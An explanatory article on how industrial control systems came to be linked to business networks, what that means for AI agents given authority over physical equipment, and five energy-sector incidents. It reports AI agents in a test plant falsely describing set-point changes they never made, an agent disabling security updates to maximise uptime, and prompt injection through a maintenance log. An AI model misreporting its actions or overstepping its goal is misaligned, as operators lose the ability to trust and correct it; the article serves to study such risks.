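# What the linking of industrial control systems to IT networks teaches about AI agents that control physical infrastructure

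## How does software move physical equipment, and what changes when an AI agent gives the commands?

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, circuit breakers and conveyors. It runs power grids, waterworks, refineries, railways and the heating in many large buildings. Information technology (IT) covers the computers and networks that store, process and move data for offices and businesses. The two developed separately. Early OT was isolated and used specialised hardware and proprietary protocols, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OT came to resemble IT as companies connected their plants to business systems and bought standard computers to run them. These changes brought hazards that the designers of the older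 equipment had not planned for. Engineers are now beginning to let AI agents, meaning software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal, send commands to the same kinds of equipment. The linking of OT to IT is probably the best available precedent for what may follow.

### One tank, one control cycle

A single water tank can illustrate most of how OT works. A pump fills the tank, and customers draw from it at a rate that changes through the day. A sensor measures the water level. A controller sits in a cabinet nearby, and an operator watches a screen in a control room some kilometres away. A float switch near the rim has its own wiring and connects only to the pump's power supply. This example uses the levels that *Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) gives for a tank in an experimental water treatment plant: a normal range of 500 to 800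 millimetres, a high alarm above 800, and a critical level above 1,000.

The controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. As long as it has power, it repeatedly reads inputs from sensors, runs a fixed program, and writes the outputs that drive the equipment. Each pass typically takes milliseconds, according to *Cyber security of OT networks* (Kumar and Vardhan, 2025).

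Suppose the operator has entered a set point, the target value that the controller tries to hold, of 650 mm, and the water stands at 620. The sensor turns that height into an electric current, by a common industrial convention somewhere between 4 milliamps for an empty tank and 20 for a full one. The PLC converts the current back into a number and subtracts it from the set point. The tank is 30 mm short. In the simplest scheme, proportional control, the pump speed is a base value plus the shortfall multiplied by a fixed gain:

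speed = base + gain × (set point − level)

With a base of 40% and a gain of half a percentage point per millimetre, the result is 40 + 0.5 × 30, or 55% of full speed. The PLC writes that figure to its output, and an electronic variable-speed drive brings the pump to that speed by setting the frequency of the current feeding its motor. The drive and pump together are the actuator, the part that turns a command into physical change. As the water rises, the sensor's current rises too, and the next pass starts from a slightly smaller shortfall.

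This formula can leave the tank below its set point. If the evening demand needs the pump at 50%, the formula gives that speed only when the level is 20 mm below the set point, so the tank settles at 630 mm. Engineers therefore add a second term that accumulates the shortfall over time and keeps raising the speed until the gap closes. They often add a third that responds to how fast the level is changing. All of this is arithmetic, so an engineer can read the program beforehand and work out what speed it will give for any sequence of levels.

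The arithmetic doesn't check whether the sensor reading is correct. If the sensor sticks at 620 mm, the pump keeps running while the real level climbs past 650 mm and then 800 mm, and the high alarm stays silent because it depends on the same sensor. The float switch protects against this failure by cutting the pump's power at 1,000 mm, whatever the PLC is commanding.

Refineries and chemical plants apply the same idea in a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators whose only job is to bring a process to a safe state. These systems follow an international standard, IEC 61511. Few water companies would hold a float switch to that standard, but both safeguards depend on being separate from the ordinary controls. Safety systems historically had no physical or logical link to those controls. NIST notes that some newer designs let the two communicate or put both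 into one device. This gives operators more information, but it also makes possible a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards that people had counted as independent.

### From the tank to the whole site

The operator's screen is part of a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, the software operators use to monitor and command many controllers, often over long distances. In one NIST example, the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new set points as required. In normal operation, the operator only changes the set point from 650 to 700, and the PLC adjusts the pump speed.

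A slow upper layer sets targets and a fast lower layer holds them. If the link to the control room fails, the PLC can keep holding the last target it received. Process engineers have long wanted this property. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), a paper on AI supervision of chemical processes, traces it to 1994 work by McAvoy and Ye, who noted that the base layer must keep a plant operable even when the instruments that analyse its chemical composition are offline.

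The Purdue model is the usual way to map these layers, from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. A team led by Theodore Williams at Purdue University developed it and published it in 1992, according to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Building a Resilient World*. The table applies the model to the tank, and its last column lists AI uses, some established and some only potential, from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies.

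| Purdue level | On the tank | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level sensor, pump and drive, float switch | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | The PLC | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | The operator's screen | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Stored readings from every tank, maintenance planning | Predicting maintenance needs, advising operators |
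| 4 and 5: business networks | Billing, purchasing, demand forecasts | Language models and agents, often on exported data |

Some people question whether the Purdue model still applies. Control Global's *Is the PERA model still pertinent?* (PERA is the wider Purdue architecture) argues that the model describes functions, and that people mistake it for a network plan because real installations resemble it so closely. Cloud services and internet-connected sensors are also hard to place in the model, since they may fall outside its levels altogether. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance still regards the model as essential to control system design, and it works well enough for describing where something sits in a system.

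### Priorities and lifetimes

NIST treats safety as the overriding priority in OT, followed by integrity and availability, and then confidentiality. For an office computer, leaking data is a much worse failure than restarting unexpectedly. For the tank, the restart is worse. A stranger gains little from learning the water level, but a controller that restarts without warning leaves the pump stopped or running without control. Ordinary security measures can also cause harm. Locking a screen after three wrong passwords is sensible in an accounts department but dangerous when an operator is trying to stop a pump. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

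The age of the equipment makes this harder. IT components last about three to five years, while OT components last 10 to 15 and sometimes longer, so a plant can easily be running equipment from an earlier generation of computing. Owners keep it because they bought it for one particular process, have spent heavily on testing it there, and would have to repeat the testing if they replaced it.

Even a software update needs thorough testing by both the vendor and the owner, and the plant may need revalidation afterwards. Many processes run continuously, so engineers have to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead. Some sites use operating systems whose vendors no longer issue fixes. Some controllers lack encryption, error logging or password protection, and don't have the spare memory to add them. A controller installed this year may well still be in use around 2040, along with any weaknesses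 it has.

CISA and its partners advise owners to update and validate AI models regularly. This is reasonable for a model whose accuracy drifts as the plant changes, but each update is also a software change, and the site is organised around making very few of those.

### What an AI agent adds

So far, the tank has run on logic that somebody wrote in advance. An agent replaces some of that logic with a model's choices. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from Australia's national cyber security centre and five partner agencies, describes an agent as an AI model joined to tools, outside data, memory and planning steps, which works without continuous human intervention and can pursue objectives that nobody has fully specified. The agencies had IT systems in mind, but loosely specified objectives matter a good deal for equipment too. The PLC receives the number 650, whereas an agent might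 be told to keep the tank in good order overnight and spend less on electricity, and would have to decide for itself how low the water may go. The agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. An agent told to spend less on electricity could similarly leave the pump off, because that costs least.

"AI" in a plant can mean two different things, however. Machine learning has been part of industrial engineering for years. A learned controller for the tank would be a model trained on past records or in a simulator. It would take in the level, the demand and the time of day, and return a pump speed between 0 and 100%. That speed may be a poor choice, and nobody may be able to explain it. But the controller can return only a pump speed, whatever the input, and engineers can test it on thousands of combinations of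 inputs and plot the results.

A language-model agent reads and writes text, and can take any action its tools permit, in any order. CISA and its partners point out that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input can produce different outputs. Because the agent reads text, it is also open to prompt injection, in which it wrongly treats text planted in its input as an instruction. A sentence in a maintenance log can affect an agent that reads the log, but not a learned controller that has no text input.

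Engineers can narrow the gap by restricting what the language model may output, though this does not ensure that the permitted actions are good. Gopali and colleagues had a model propose three drain actions for the tank in a fixed format, each with a rate of at most 60 mm per time step and a duration of 5 to 50 steps. The format did not allow adding water. A forecasting model predicted the level, and the program added each proposed drain to the forecast and discarded any that would raise the peak. No invalid action got through, but the system prevented an overflow breach in only 5 of 15 trials. It still outperformed two conventional forecasting models. The trials used recorded data with injected disturbances instead of a live plant.

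Language models commonly take seconds to answer, while a PLC completes its cycle in milliseconds. Speed therefore also makes an agent far better suited to doing the operator's job, or part of the supervisory system's, than to replacing the PLC. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents adjust an air-handling test plant in South Korea. Their program prompted the agent to continue every ten minutes, and the plant's own PLC kept running the equipment in between.

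### Four grades of authority

A program's Purdue level doesn't determine what it is allowed to change. An agent in a distant data centre could hold a password that lets it write to level 1. Ranking software by its authority is more useful here. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents in IT operations, ranks systems by the strongest action they took in evaluations without a new human decision, and gives no weight to model size or fluency. For physical equipment, what a system is permitted to do seems a better basis for ranking than what it has done, because an agent that has only ever read data may still write if it has permission. ASD's ACSC and its partners likewise hold that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

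| Grade | What the agent may do on the tank | What still stands between a bad choice and a flood |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading data | Report that the pump is using more power than last month | Everything that was there before |
| 2. Recommending | Suggest a set point of 700 mm before the morning peak | The operator who must enter it, the PLC's program, the float switch |
| 3. Changing set points within limits | Choose any set point from 550 to 750 mm, moving it by at most 50 mm an hour | The limits, the PLC's program, the float switch |
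| 4. Changing control logic | Alter the gain, the alarm level or the limits themselves | The float switch, if it is truly separate |

Write access begins at grade three. It is permission to change a set point, a command or control logic, rather than only read data. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) has a similar scale for computer networks, from read-only assistants to closed-loop controllers. In a plant, the PLC closed the loop long before AI arrived, so the top grade here concerns who writes the loop's control logic.

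The risk depends on the equipment as well as the grade. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) contrasts a coding agent, whose changes to a software repository people can reverse, with an agent that sends control commands to a chemical process, whose effects they cannot. An operator can put the tank's set point back to 650 in a second, but that won't bring back water that has already overflowed. Grade three on a chemical reactor could easily be more dangerous than grade four on an ornamental fountain.

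At grade one, a wrong report causes harm when people believe it and, for instance, replace a sound pump or keep a failing one. At grade two, the agent also proposes a specific action and relies on a person to judge it. That protection depends on how carefully the operator checks each suggestion, and operators may well become less careful after the first few hundred good ones.

Grade three has already been used on real equipment, in the experiment by Joo and Kim. Every command went through a runtime check, which is fixed, non-AI logic that tests each proposed action against limits before it reaches equipment. The check tested whether the agent was allowed to change that set point, whether the value was in range, whether a person had intervened recently, and how far and how fast the set point had already moved. The agents brought the temperature or humidity measure into its target band in 12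 of 14 runs. The check refused 25 of their 61 commands, 15 of them because they named a set point that was off limits for the run. The agents had not been told which set point was allowed, so those 15 refusals reflect the test's design as well as the agents' judgement. Their false reports are harder to excuse. In at least four runs they reported changes they had never made, and in one of these an agent issued no command for over three hours while describing five adjustments.

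Limits of this kind don't prevent bad choices within them. They would allow an agent to hold the tank level at 550 mm on the evening of a large fire, or to wear out the pump by moving the set point up and down all night.

At grade four, an agent can change the code that the other grades rely on to stay fixed, including the limits at grade three. An agent that can edit those limits is therefore at grade four, however its owner classifies it. *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026) proposes an architecture in which some agents generate the control logic for individual devices, while others construct the supervisory logic and verify the complete application. This is attractive because the work takes a lot of skilled labour. But mistakes at this grade can stay hidden for longer. A wrong set point shows on the operator's screen within minutes, whereas a wrong line in the program may have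 no effect until a combination of level and demand that occurs once a year. Partly for this reason, many PLCs have a key switch, and NIST recommends leaving it in the "Run" position except while somebody is actively programming the device.

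## Why were control systems connected to business networks?

A key switch protects a controller because someone has to be at the cabinet to turn it. Early control systems relied almost entirely on this kind of physical protection. Few outsiders understood the proprietary equipment, and owners worried mostly about physical attack and misuse of the site.

By the late 1990s this was changing. Companies were adopting standard technology, including Microsoft Windows, Unix-like operating systems and the networking protocols of the Internet. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2004), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, is a useful record because it dates from the middle of the change.

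### What the owners wanted

One reason was that standard computers and software were cheaper than proprietary ones. Companies also wanted better performance. A water company that ran its operator's screen on Windows could buy the computer from many suppliers and hire people who already knew how to maintain it. But its system also had the security weaknesses of Windows, which many people knew about.

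Managers also wanted the data. A control system produces readings constantly, and many sites keep them in a data historian, a database for time-stamped measurements. On an isolated site, only the people in the control room can use these readings unless somebody copies them out. With a link to the office network, the water company could compare the water it pumped each day with the water it billed for, and a growing difference would suggest a leak.

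Distance was another reason for connecting control systems. Wells, pumping stations and substations lie far apart, and GAO notes that remote sites often have no staff. A company with forty water tanks must either send people to each one or monitor and adjust them all from one place. Equipment vendors had a similar problem, since one vendor might support the same pump drive at hundreds of sites. Organisations therefore often left dial-up modems open so that engineers could diagnose faults, do maintenance and check the equipment's status remotely.

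GAO called the advantages of connecting control systems to business networks significant, even as it warned of the risks. It noted that engineers could monitor and control a process from different points on the company network. A technician who sees from the office that a pump has drawn more power every week for a month can replace a bearing before the pump fails. Without the link, the first warning may be a call from a customer with no water. Security reports seldom include the failures that early warnings prevented, so they tend to make the owners look more careless than they probably were.

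### Whoever could reach a controller could command it

The problem was how the older equipment handled the messages it received. Modbus, which the controller maker Modicon developed in 1979, is still one of the most widely used industrial protocols. One device sends requests and the others respond. According to Kumar and Vardhan, a message contains the receiving device's address, a code for the requested function, the data, and an error check. For the tank, the supervisory system might send the PLC a message that amounts to "device 7, store the number 650 where you keep the set point".

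That message doesn't identify the sender or show that the sender was authorized to give the command. The error check detects messages garbled by electrical noise, but it doesn't catch a well-formed message from an unauthorized person or one that a colleague sends to the wrong device by mistake.

This was a reasonable design for 1979. The original wiring joined only two devices over a short distance. A later standard, RS-485, allowed longer cables with several devices on each, but the cable would still usually have stayed on the owner's property. Anyone who could send a message was probably an employee or a contractor with permission to be there. The site's gates and locks controlled access, as passwords do on an office network, so the designers could assume that anyone able to reach a controller was entitled to command it.

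*Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) describes Modbus TCP, the Ethernet version of Modbus, as a protocol that lets a client both read and write a device's memory addresses. Reading and writing use the same connection, so a computer connected to fetch the tank level for a report may also be able to change the set point, unless the PLC or something else on the network blocks it. The owner may think the link is read-only when it also allows writing.

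Modbus TCP places the old Modbus messages inside ordinary network packets. This let controllers share cables and switches with office computers, but the basic protocol still did not check who sent a message. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), a survey by the security company Bitsight, describes small converters that link a serial port to an Internet-protocol network, often with a default password or no password. Through such a converter, an older controller designed for a single cable in a locked building could receive messages from much further away.

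### How the links added up

The connections between control systems and business networks came one at a time, and the tank example shows how this could happen. Few companies would have agreed to put a controller on the Internet if somebody had proposed it outright.

Suppose the finance department asks for daily pumping volumes, so an engineer links the supervisory system to a database on the office network. A year later, the vendor of the pump drive offers a cheaper support contract if its technicians can dial in, and the maintenance manager has a modem installed. Then the on-call operator, tired of driving out at two in the morning, asks to change set points from a laptop at home. Each request is sensible, but each goes to a different manager, who considers only the benefit and risk of that one connection.

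This kind of approval misses how the risks combine. The engineer who approved the finance link was thinking about a controller and a database. But the office network had other links, and GAO points out that such networks often connected to business partners and to the Internet. Anything that could get into the office network could now reach the tank, directly or through other computers. When the company later added a supplier to that network, it also increased the tank's exposure, probably without involving anyone from the waterworks in the decision.

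### The evidence against isolation

Sean McGurk, who directed the national cybersecurity and communications centre at the US Department of Homeland Security, gave some of the strongest evidence on how many sites had such links. He testified on 25 May 2011 at a hearing that the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform published as *Cybersecurity* (2011). In hundreds of vulnerability assessments at private companies, he said, his department had never found the operations network separated from the business network. The assessors found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

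The more links a system has, the more likely it is that at least one is badly secured. Suppose that each link has a 2% chance of being badly secured at any given time, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* links are sound is then 0.98 to the power *n*, which is 94% for the tank's three links, 80% for 11, and less than 1% for 250. The 2% is only an illustration, and real faults are unlikely to be independent. Umbelino argues that a contractor that misconfigures a device at one site has probably done the same at every other site it equipped.

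McGurk's sample wasn't random, because the assessments were voluntary and some of the companies that received help had already had an intruder. A plant with isolated equipment might never have asked for an assessment. His figures also don't distinguish a guarded data feed from an open modem, and a link to the business network is not the same as a link to the Internet. Even so, hundreds of assessments without an exception make it hard to believe that isolation was normal in American industry in 2011.

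Owners could have such links without knowing it, because the links didn't always appear on the drawings. In July 2026, CISA (2026) urged even water organisations with mature security programmes to check their external connections, since operators, vendors and contractors had installed cellular modems that might not be documented. Attackers hit more than 100 exposed US water systems that month. Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Warns Water Utilities* that many of the controllers involved had no firewall or gateway between them and the Internet.

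The cellular modem is the successor to the dial-up line, and owners choose it for much the same reasons. It may be the only practical way to reach a pump house or a substation, but it also makes the owner hard to find. *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), a report by Censys, which scans the Internet for connected devices, puts about 70% of exposed industrial hosts on consumer and mobile networks. A researcher who finds a controller there can often identify only the telephone company, which has no authority over the equipment, so the utility that runs it may never learn that it is exposed.

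### Counting the exposed devices

Censys observed about 134,000 exposed industrial hosts worldwide in early 2026, about 4% more than in 2024, with over 40,000 of them in the United States. Other counts range from about half of Censys's worldwide total to well above it. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) provides one of the most careful counts. It includes only addresses that completed an exchange in an industrial protocol, because an open network port doesn't prove that an industrial device is behind it. It then checks those addresses for honeypots, which are decoys that imitate real devices so that defenders can study intruders.

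| Count | Period | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodda and Mavroudis | Published August 2025 | Devices on 15 protocols, found through the search engine Shodan | 68,243 |
| Mladenov and colleagues | April 2024 to January 2025 | Addresses on 17 protocols, in 175 countries | About 150,000, of which 15% to 25% are probably decoys |
| Umbelino | 2025 | Addresses seen per month on 15 protocols | About 180,000 |
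| Censys | Early 2026 | Hosts running industrial control services and tools | About 134,000 |

The results differ partly because the surveys cover different protocols and recognise devices in different ways. Rodda and Mavroudis had to search by common port numbers or for identifying text in a device's reply, which misses equipment with unusual settings. Many devices also change address often, so one controller can appear several times in a month's total. Counts differ even for a single protocol. In an earlier comparison by the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring group, Censys detected 54,770 devices using Modbus, Shodan 33,036, and a third service, Shadowserver, about 6,300.

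Decoys add to the uncertainty. Mladenov and colleagues estimate that decoys made up about 15% of the addresses they found in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025, and up to 92% for some protocols. If a quarter of their 150,000 addresses were decoys, more than 110,000 real systems would remain. Their study used raw scans from Censys, so its rough agreement with Censys' own total is weaker evidence than agreement between independent scans would be.

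These counts suggest that tens of thousands of devices, and probably over 100,000, are reachable from the internet, which the designers of the older protocols never expected. They don't show how many waterworks and power stations a stranger could switch off. Around half of the devices in Umbelino's survey use Modbus or Niagara Fox, a system for managing large buildings, and an exposed ventilation controller in a shopping centre matters much less than an exposed pump. Some exposed devices also require a password. However, the surveys leave out any PLC that is reachable only from an office laptop, which is the kind of link McGurk described.

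### Why the old protocols remain in use

Companies connected control systems to business networks despite official warnings. A US presidential commission said in October 1997 that the spread of SCADA in the energy industry was making it easier to cause serious damage by cyber means. GAO repeated the concern in 2004 and said one obstacle to securing control systems was a perception that it might not be worth the money.

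Secure versions of some industrial protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but few operators use them. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises the reasons operators in five sectors gave in interviews, the results of which CISA published in February 2026. Upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the component did originally. Some protective messages on the power grid must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators feared that older devices would take too long to do the extra computation. They also worried about digital certificates, the electronic credentials that let one device verify another, because an expired certificate could make a device discard a critical safety message.

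Operators resisted securing their protocols partly because many of them thought it meant encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace. Signing a message without encrypting it lets the receiver confirm who sent it and that nobody has altered it, while leaving the contents readable. Signing would supply most of what Modbus lacks, and the operators said they wanted it. But they manage the field devices while security teams manage the certificates used for signing, and often neither group is fully responsible for keeping the certificates current.

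Umbelino estimates that some of the hardware stays in service for 20 to 30 years, so replacement is slow. A secured form of Modbus exists, but very few sites have adopted it. Many operators instead keep the old protocol and put a gateway in front of it, or rely on firewalls and segmentation (dividing the network into zones and restricting what may pass between them). This costs less and leaves the controller unchanged. Rodda and Mavroudis call it a pragmatic choice, given what changing the equipment can cost, but say it has a single point of failure. A gateway can check messages that pass through it, but a PLC behind it still executes any well-formed command that arrives by another route, such as a forgotten modem.

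## What went wrong when nobody meant harm?

A link between systems can cause damage without an intruder, as five failures in North American energy systems between 1999 and 2008 show. Their triggers included a software update, a database change and a computer worm that nobody had aimed at the site. Most involved an unrecorded dependency, where one part of a system relied on another but the people at work had no drawing, procedure or warning that showed it. In some, operators also could no longer monitor the equipment they were running, and in one control room they didn't realise this. Connections between OT and office networks were the main cause at two nuclear plants, Hatch and Davis-Besse, but had much less to do with the other three failures.

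### An office update that stopped a reactor

On 7 March 2008 an engineer installed a software update on a computer on the business network of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Washington Post, 2008) describes what followed, drawing on a report to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and on the company's spokeswoman. When the updated computer restarted, it reset data on the control system. The safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in the level of the water that cools the fuel, and automatically shut down Unit 2.

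The software kept data synchronised between machines on the two networks, so restarting one reset the other. A link that supplies an office with plant readings seldom needs to send data back to the plant, but this one did so, which made an office computer part of the reactor's control system even though nobody had decided that it should be.

Treating a missing reading as a dangerous one is a sound rule for a reactor. The company said the emergency systems had performed as designed and the plant was never in danger, so the harm was an unnecessary shutdown. The network connection was plainly the main cause. If the business network had been isolated, the same restart would have interrupted some office work. Plant engineers later removed every network connection between the affected servers, which suggests the plant could run without them.

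### A worm that came in behind the firewall

At FirstEnergy Nuclear, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a firewall between the corporate network and the outside world blocked the kind of traffic the Slammer worm used to spread. But a consultant who supplied software for one of the company's servers had a leased data line that connected to the corporate network behind the firewall, and the corporate network was connected to the plant's network.

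Slammer copied itself to randomly chosen addresses. In information notice 2003-14, NRC (2003) traced its route from a server at the consultant's company, down the leased line and into the corporate and plant networks. On 25 January 2003, Slammer generated so much traffic that the site's computers could no longer communicate. At 4:50 p.m. the operators lost the display that summarises the reactor's safety condition, and it stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. The plant process computer failed at 5:13 p.m. and was unavailable for just over six hours.

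The physical consequences were slight, partly through luck. The plant had been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the reactor head. OODA Loop (2003), a security news digest, reported that the safety display also had an analogue backup, which the worm did not affect. The control and protection functions kept working by design. In a statement that OODA Loop quoted, the NRC said its regulations require safety-related systems to be isolated or to have send-only communication.

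The firewall's designers had chosen the right rule, but it applied at only one of two entrances. They had also relied on the corporate firewall to protect the plant network. After the worm, the company put a second firewall between the two networks and began requiring a record of every external connection.

### A flooded network with no way in from outside

Disconnecting the office network would not have helped at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama. On 19 August 2006, both recirculation pumps at Unit 3 stopped. These pumps drive water through the reactor core. Without them, the flow is too low for the power the core is producing, and a reactor of this type can become unstable. The operators shut the reactor down manually, as plant procedures required.

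Each pump ran on a variable-speed drive, like the one on the water tank. The controllers for both drives had stopped responding, and so had the PLC for the condensate demineralizer, which purifies water for the plant. All of them shared one internal network. NRC (2007) reported in notice 2007-15 that excessive traffic on that network was the cause. On basic networks, some messages go to every device, and each device must spend time reading them even when they are meant for another. If too many arrive, a device responds late or locks up.

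The plant had two pumps and a duplicated PLC for the demineralizer, but this redundancy did not prevent a common-cause failure because they all shared one network. Later tests at the site showed that the existing 10-megabit-per-second cable could deliver enough traffic to disable the drives. The designers had apparently never checked whether the drives could tolerate that much traffic.

Nobody established where the traffic came from. The Register (2007) described the demineralizer's PLC as the apparent source, but the NRC's notice said the PLC might have started the flood or been affected by it too, and information from the PLC's vendor favoured the second explanation. The NRC's letter to Congress (July 2007) confirmed that the source was still undetermined, but ruled out a cyberattack because the control network had no connection to networks that reached outside the plant. So the main cause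 at Browns Ferry was again connectivity, this time among the plant's own machines. The company disconnected the drives from the network before restarting the reactor, and installed firewalls to limit the traffic that could reach them.

### A database change on a working pipeline

Escaping fuel directly killed more people at Bellingham, Washington, than in any of the other four accidents. On 10 June 1999, an Olympic Pipe Line Company pipeline burst and released about 237,000 gallons (roughly 900,000 litres) of gasoline into a creek. The gasoline caught fire about an hour and a half later. Two ten-year-old boys died of their burns, and an 18-year-old man, probably overcome by fumes, died in the water.

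The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the accident in *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002). Shortly before 3 p.m., a pipeline operator on temporary assignment as system administrator began adding records for pump vibration readings to the supervisory system's historical database. He had no formal training in the software, and he was working on the computer that was running the pipeline. The backup computer received the new records too, because the two computers automatically copied each other's databases.

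Meanwhile, another operator was switching delivery from one customer to another. Pressure normally rose during a switch, and operators dealt with it by starting a second pump at the unstaffed Woodinville station. The supervisory system usually collected readings every three seconds, but that afternoon the interval grew just as the operator needed the pump.

| Time (p.m.) | On the pipeline | Interval between readings |
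|---|---|---|
| Until 3:19 | Delivery switches and pressure starts to rise | About 3 seconds |
| 3:19 | The command to start the Woodinville pump fails | About 30 seconds |
| 3:21 to 3:27 | An electrician stops a pump at another station after a call from the operator | More than 400 seconds |
| 3:27 to 3:28 | The backup computer takes over, a valve closes and the pipe bursts | Normal for almost a minute |
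| 3:28 to 3:42 | The remaining pumps shut down | Almost no new readings |
| 3:42 to 3:48 | The first computer returns | Briefly normal, then about 100 seconds |

The inlet valve at Bayview, a terminal that had opened six months earlier, closed automatically because pressure inside the terminal was high. Gasoline still moving down the line backed up against the valve.

The operators didn't know that the pipe had burst. The backup computer had recorded the sudden drop in pressure, but they probably couldn't see this record until 4:04, and the company had not yet built a screen to display pressure trends at Bayview. Leak-detection software ran on a separate computer, but it depended on the supervisory system for its data and needed at least 15 minutes of readings. With a supervisor's approval, the operator restarted the line between 4:11 and 4:17. The first leak alert came at 4:29, at about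 the time an employee on his way home reported smelling gasoline. The company estimated that a third of the spill escaped during the restart.

The computer failure was only one cause of the deaths. The NTSB listed five probable causes, with the database work last. The first was excavation damage in 1994, which gouged the pipe. Inspections in 1996 and 1997 found signs of the damage, but the company decided not to dig. Pressure at the break reached about 1,433 pounds per square inch, slightly below the company's limit of 1,440 and far below the 1,820 the pipe had withstood in a 1966 test. The NTSB concluded that an undamaged pipe would probably have held.

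A relief valve at Bayview was also unreliable. It had arrived with the wrong pressure range, and the company's attempts to adjust it did not fix the problem. High pressure had closed the inlet valve 41 times in six months, and each time the operators had kept the surge below the level that later broke the pipe. They were in effect compensating for the faulty relief valve, which they could do only while the supervisory system responded. The NTSB judged that the operator would probably have prevented the surge on 10 June if the system had kept responding.

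The pipeline's control network was linked to the office network and had a dial-in connection, with no proper firewall, but investigators found no evidence that an intruder had used either. The important dependency was within one computer, which both kept historical records and controlled the pipeline. All the operators shared a single login with enough privileges for one task to take all the computing power. The software allowed staff to change the database while the pipeline was running, so nothing forced them to treat the change as a risk to the pipeline.

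### Alarms that stopped without warning

The Bellingham operators could at least tell that their commands were failing. On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility whose nuclear subsidiary ran Davis-Besse, didn't know anything was wrong with their computers. The company's alarm program gave them visual and audible signals of events on their part of the grid. According to IT World Canada's account of the official interim report, the program failed, which "may have contributed significantly" to the blackout that followed.

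An alarm program that has stopped produces the same silence as a grid with no faults. The designers had not given the operators a reliable way to tell the two apart. The tank's high alarm has a similar weakness when its sensor sticks. (Too many alarms cause different problems, which belong with the limits of human oversight.)

The physical chain of failures began when a power plant at Eastlake shut down unexpectedly. Three high-capacity lines then short-circuited against trees that FirstEnergy had failed to trim. According to EE Power's *DOE report says blackout was FirstEnergy's fault*, the loss of another line, Sammis-Star, set off the cascade. That loss closed the main path for power from eastern into northern Ohio, and the load moved onto lines in neighbouring areas that could not sustain it. The blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, according to the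 U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

FirstEnergy could have prevented this by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, as the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported from the final findings. That would have meant deliberately cutting off customers' power, which operators have no reason to do when they believe the grid is healthy.

Accounts differ on how much the software was to blame. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) described a fault in about four million lines of code, but noted that the final report mostly blamed poor communications, inadequate training and untrimmed trees. The North American Electric Reliability Council's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) went further, denying that events such as "the alarm processor failed" were causes at all and blaming the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. This seems right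 about responsibility, because somebody has to decide how operators will learn that an alarm program has failed. It is less useful to an engineer, who still needs to know which failure to guard against.

None of these findings suggests that a connection to an office network contributed to the blackout, and the interim report found no evidence of sabotage. The same bug could have disabled the alarms in a completely isolated control room. The blackout shows what can happen when operators depend on software to see their equipment, but it is only weak evidence about connecting OT to IT. It also led the investigators to call for mandatory reliability rules.

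### Who already knew

In four of the five cases, somebody had an important piece of the missing information before the incident. Technicians at Hatch knew that computers on the two networks communicated in both directions. The company had discovered this while looking for security weaknesses and hadn't yet corrected it. But the engineer who installed the update didn't know that the software synchronised data, and an AI agent with the same task and the same instructions would have had no more warning.

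Eleven months before the worm at Davis-Besse, the NRC had issued a security order alerting plants to outside connections that bypassed their protections. FirstEnergy's IT staff handled the order and did not tell the plant's computer engineers. Those engineers also didn't know that Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw six months earlier. Before the Browns Ferry incident, the technical literature had already described industrial devices locking up under heavy network traffic. At Bellingham, the administrator saw database errors from about 3:10, nearly nine minutes before the pump command failed. He checked his records, found nothing wrong and left the control centre without telling the operators.

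A dependency that one group knows well is effectively unrecorded if the person about to make a change has no way to see it. A complete list of connections would have helped at Davis-Besse. It would have helped less at Browns Ferry, because it would have shown that the drives were on the network but not how much traffic they could handle, which only a test could reveal.

Testing has limits too. The NTSB sensibly recommended that pipeline companies try out database changes on a separate computer first, a precaution that might have caught the Bellingham fault. But when investigators later fed faulty records into the software repeatedly, they could not reproduce the slowdown. The NTSB concluded that the exact fault would probably never be known.

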